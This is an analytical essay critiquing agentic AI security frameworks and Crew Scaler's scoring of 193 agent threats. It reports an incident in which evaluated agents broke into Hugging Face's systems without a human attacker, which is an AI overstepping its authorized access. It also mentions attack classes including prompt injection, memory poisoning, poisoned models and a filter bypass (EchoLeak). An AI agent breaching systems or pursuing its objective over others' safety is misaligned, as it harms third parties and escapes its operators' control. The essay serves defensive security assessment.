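Even unguided red teams miss some kinds of failure, because their job is to behave like attackers. This may explain why all seven additions concern attacks, although 11 of the original 27 entries are safety failures. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Reports of such cases can reveal failures that no red team would think to stage.

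An incident in July 2026, a month after the revision, is a small test of this kind. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human attacker involved. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) notes that investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

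At least three of the original categories fit this incident well: insufficient isolation, excessive agency, and putting an objective ahead of the safety of other systems. None of the seven new ones does. Cross calls the incident a supply chain risk, although Microsoft's definition of that category requires a compromised component. The first edition therefore covers the incident, but two analysts could easily give it different labels.

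In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in November that poisoned training data or model files could make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Microsoft's new supply chain compromise category, as described in June, covers plugins, tools and prompt templates that deliver instructions in ordinary language, but not poisoned models. The "agent compromise" category in the first edition, from 2025, does include a model under an attacker's control, so a team that tested only the seven additions could miss a threat that Microsoft had already listed.

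## Scoring sixteen security frameworks against 193 agent threats

A team can overlook a threat because it tests only part of a list, or because the document it follows never mentions the threat. In March 2026 Crew Scaler, a nonprofit that promotes the safe adoption of AI, checked 16 security frameworks for missing threats. It measured each framework's guidance coverage, the share of 193 agent threats that the framework addresses. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, a set of five documents that includes the agentic Top 10, scored highest at 65.3%. That percentage depends heavily on what counts as addressing a threat and on how finely the list divides threats.

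### From a technical description to a score

Crew Scaler's researchers first compiled a technical description of multi-agent systems. They then used generative AI to help work out what could go wrong in them, and experts checked the results. The researchers describe the threats as plausible routes of attack, not necessarily known vulnerabilities or real attacks.

Many of the threats are very specific. One concerns Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method in which an agent simulates many sequences of actions and records how well each turns out. If agents share these records, an attacker who reads them could infer which targets an agent scores highly.

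The final list has 193 threats in nine groups:

| Group | Threats | Share of list | Best framework (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 34 | 17.6% | CDAO toolkit (1.71) |
| Non-determinism | 34 | 17.6% | CDAO toolkit (1.68) |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | 17.6% | ATLAS (2.09) |
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | 10.9% | OWASP (2.00) |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | 9.8% | OWASP (2.16) |
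| Memory poisoning | 16 | 8.3% | OWASP (2.12) |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | 8.3% | ATLAS (2.06) |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | 6.2% | ENISA framework (1.83) |
| Injection | 7 | 3.6% | OWASP, CDAO toolkit and ATLAS (2.14) |

The CDAO toolkit is a guide to responsible generative AI from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. Non-determinism covers problems that arise because an agent can respond differently to the same input.

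The researchers scored each framework on every threat, giving a 1 for minimal guidance, a 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and a 3 for a direct and specific way to reduce the threat. They counted a threat as covered if the framework scored at least 2 on it. The table below also gives results for a stricter threshold of 3. Its threat counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Framework | Score of 2 or 3 | Score of 3 |
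|---|---|---|
| OWASP's initiative | 126 (65.3%) | 28 (14.5%) |
| CDAO toolkit | 120 (62.2%) | 9 (4.7%) |
| ATFAA/SHIELD | 120 (62.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 (52.8%) | 19 (9.8%) |

ATFAA/SHIELD, by two researchers at Amazon Web Services, combines a list of nine threats to agents with six kinds of defence. The ATLAS result is out of date because it is based on the spring 2025 release, and MITRE added a set of agent techniques that autumn.

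### What counts as covered

With the stricter threshold, OWASP still leads, but its coverage falls by more than three-quarters. ATLAS moves from fourth place to second because it describes more threats directly than the two frameworks it overtakes, although it touches on fewer overall. The second column is more useful to a developer looking for specific instructions, while a manager who wants a broad checklist might prefer the first.

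The score of 2 is generous. The US Government Accountability Office's AI framework, which helps auditors check federal agencies, scored 2 on 79 threats and never scored 3. That gives it 40.9% coverage, even though Crew Scaler itself describes the framework as having no specific technical controls. Much of its credit comes from general requirements, such as keeping data secure and making a system's behaviour traceable.

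General guidance is of some use against agent threats. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarize public comments on agent security in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They report wide agreement that basic cybersecurity practices still matter for agents but need adapting. A rule to protect stored data applies to an agent's memory, but the developer still has to work out how to stop the agent from storing an attacker's instructions.

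Crew Scaler also ranked the frameworks by "maturity", using a formula that gives 60% of the weight to the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 40% to coverage. If *c* is the share of threats that score at least 2 and *s* is the share that score 3, the rescaled average is (*c* + *s*) / 2. The formula then simplifies:

maturity = 0.6 × (*c* + *s*) / 2 + 0.4 × *c* = 0.7*c* + 0.3*s*

For OWASP, this gives 0.7 × 0.653 + 0.3 × 0.145, or about 0.50. A threat with only indirect guidance therefore earns 0.7 points, and one with direct guidance earns 1. ATLAS ranks behind the CDAO toolkit and ATFAA/SHIELD, but it would overtake both if indirect guidance earned 0.3 points instead. OWASP leads on both measures, so it would stay first under any weighting of the two.

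### Would a second scorer agree?

Crew Scaler's researchers did the scoring themselves, and their results include no measure of agreement between independent scorers. The expert check of the threat list doesn't show whether scorers would agree, because an expert can agree that a threat is plausible and still disagree about whether a document addresses it.

Small disagreements between scorers could change the ranking. OWASP scored a 2 on 98 of the 193 threats, six more than each of the next two frameworks. If a second scorer lowered seven of those scores to a 1 and changed nothing else, OWASP would fall to third. The Accountability Office's framework is even more sensitive to the scorer's judgment. Its coverage could fall from 40.9% to zero if a scorer required any technical detail for a 2.

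Two people could test this by independently scoring a random sample of threats for several frameworks. They should report how often they agree on the boundary between 1 and 2, because that boundary alone determines the headline percentages.

The published summary also incorrectly states that no framework covers a majority of any group of threats. OWASP covers 65.3% of the whole list, so it must cover more than half of at least one group.

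### Are the 193 threats distinct and equally important?

TechIntelPro's *Crew Scaler Releases Agentic AI Security Study* (2026), which reprints the press release, describes the same comparison as covering more than 1,000 distinct risks. The totals differ because they count different units. Each of the 193 threats is a heading with one or more scenarios beneath it. The heading on monitoring how agents make decisions has 23 scenarios and the one on information that leaks through monitoring messages has only one, but each heading contributes half a percentage point to a framework's coverage.

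Some headings overlap. Identity and trust exploitation, for example, both include attacks in which a compromised agent can make its output appear on a dashboard under a trusted agent's name, because the dashboard doesn't verify who wrote it. Requiring agents to sign their messages cryptographically would address the attacks under both headings, so a framework that recommends this could earn credit twice.

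Monte Carlo tree search also has headings in both the data leakage and non-determinism groups. These are different problems, but a framework that never discusses this planning method will probably lose points for both.

An invented example shows the effect of such choices. Suppose a list has ten threats. Framework A covers six, including memory poisoning. Framework B covers seven, but not memory poisoning. The list's authors then split memory poisoning into five threats: false facts, false instructions, false records of past successes, false tool descriptions and false user preferences. Framework A's advice on memory applies to all five.

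| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of 10 | 6 (60%) | 7 (70%) |
| After the split, 14 threats | 10 (71%) | 7 (50%) |

A now scores higher than B, although neither framework has changed. If the authors had instead split a threat that neither framework covers, A would have fallen to 43% and B to 50%. A list that divides threats finely where one framework has a lot of advice will therefore favour that framework, even if nobody intended it.

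The groups also aren't weighted by how likely or harmful their threats are. Data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation account for 53% of the list, while injection accounts for under 4%, even though Microsoft's red team found indirect prompt injection the most reliable way into an agent. Injection's actual share is higher than that figure because some injection attacks also appear in other groups.

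Based on the published figures, OWASP averages about 1.61 across the three largest groups and 2.01 across the rest. Counting all nine groups equally would raise its overall average from 1.80 to about 1.87. Group size therefore matters less here than the choice between a threshold of 2 and a threshold of 3. Crew Scaler expected an average of at least 2, which OWASP would miss with either weighting.

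Weighting groups equally would be no more correct than weighting threats equally. A company whose agents move money may care more about identity than about everything in the non-determinism group. It could instead weight each threat by its own estimates of how likely the threat is and how much harm it would do.

### Documented threats and demonstrated ones

Every threat on Crew Scaler's list counts the same, whether or not anyone has carried it out. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 66 studies published between 2022 and 2026 and groups the threats they describe into 32 families. It then looks separately at studies in which researchers attacked a working agent.

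To enter this second group, a study had to describe at least one attack in enough detail to assess it, and its authors had to release something others could inspect, such as code, attack prompts or test data. Twenty-two studies qualified:

| | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tested single agents | 16 |
| Tested multi-agent systems | 6 |
| Also tested a defence (of either kind) | 7 |

Most of the attacks involve prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety rules), memory poisoning or tools. The review found less evidence on weak human oversight, failures in shared infrastructure and attacks that persist from one session to the next. It also examined 11 security benchmarks, ten of which test only single agents. The benchmarks are not additional evidence, because ten of the 11 come from studies already among the 22.

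These counts cover only experiments with public materials, which leaves out many that companies run privately. Baek and colleagues therefore warn against treating a gap in their sample as a gap in all research. Releasing code also doesn't prove that anyone else has reproduced the result.

Even so, only six of the 22 studies cover multi-agent systems, the subject of Crew Scaler's 193 threats. Many of those threats may be real, but a framework is not necessarily flawed because it omits an untested one. Its authors may have chosen to use the space for proven threats.

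A demonstration can also prove less than it appears to. An agent that writes "I will transfer the money" may not have transferred any. Baek and colleagues distinguish three results that researchers often report as a successful attack: changing what the model writes, changing what the agent decides to do, and causing a harmful change that someone can verify, such as a deleted file.

Advice to arrange agents in a chain could reduce one threat and increase another, but a scorecard would add points for the reduction without subtracting any for the increase. In one of the multi-agent experiments, an attacker intercepted messages between agents to make them change their answers to multiple-choice questions, and chains of agents were particularly vulnerable. In another, one agent tried to extract invented personal details that another agent held, and chains were generally among the systems that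 leaked less. The experiments differed in several ways, so they don't show exactly how much a chain helps or hurts.

### Where a framework is silent

A scorecard is most useful for finding subjects that a framework leaves out, because those gaps remain even if someone changes the threshold or splits a threat. A team that relies on OWASP could see from the group averages that ENISA's framework scores higher on timing and monitoring, and read that part. The team could also look for threats that score 1 in every document it uses.

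Five threats scored 1 in all 16 frameworks. Two involve planning with Monte Carlo tree search, and a third involves planning with hierarchical task networks, which break a goal into smaller tasks. A team whose agents use either method has good reason to analyse the risks itself, and other teams can ignore all three. The fourth concerns attacks that exploit an agent's attempts to use limited resources efficiently. The fifth, "other multi-agent trust exploitation risks", isn't a meaningful gap because it is a catch-all that no document could address specifically.

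Readers still need to check the documents, because the lowest score, 1, means "minimal guidance", which could be a passing mention or nothing at all. They also need to consider each framework's scope. Cisco's framework for securing Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents exchange messages, scored above 1 on only 28 threats. That is a reason to combine it with other guidance, but it may still be the best document for a developer who uses that protocol.

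A team can use the threats a framework omits to decide what to read, but a high score doesn't show that the framework protects anyone. For example, advice to install a filter against prompt injection could earn a 3, although Copilot's filter failed to stop EchoLeak. Attacking agents built with and without a framework's advice would be a more direct test.
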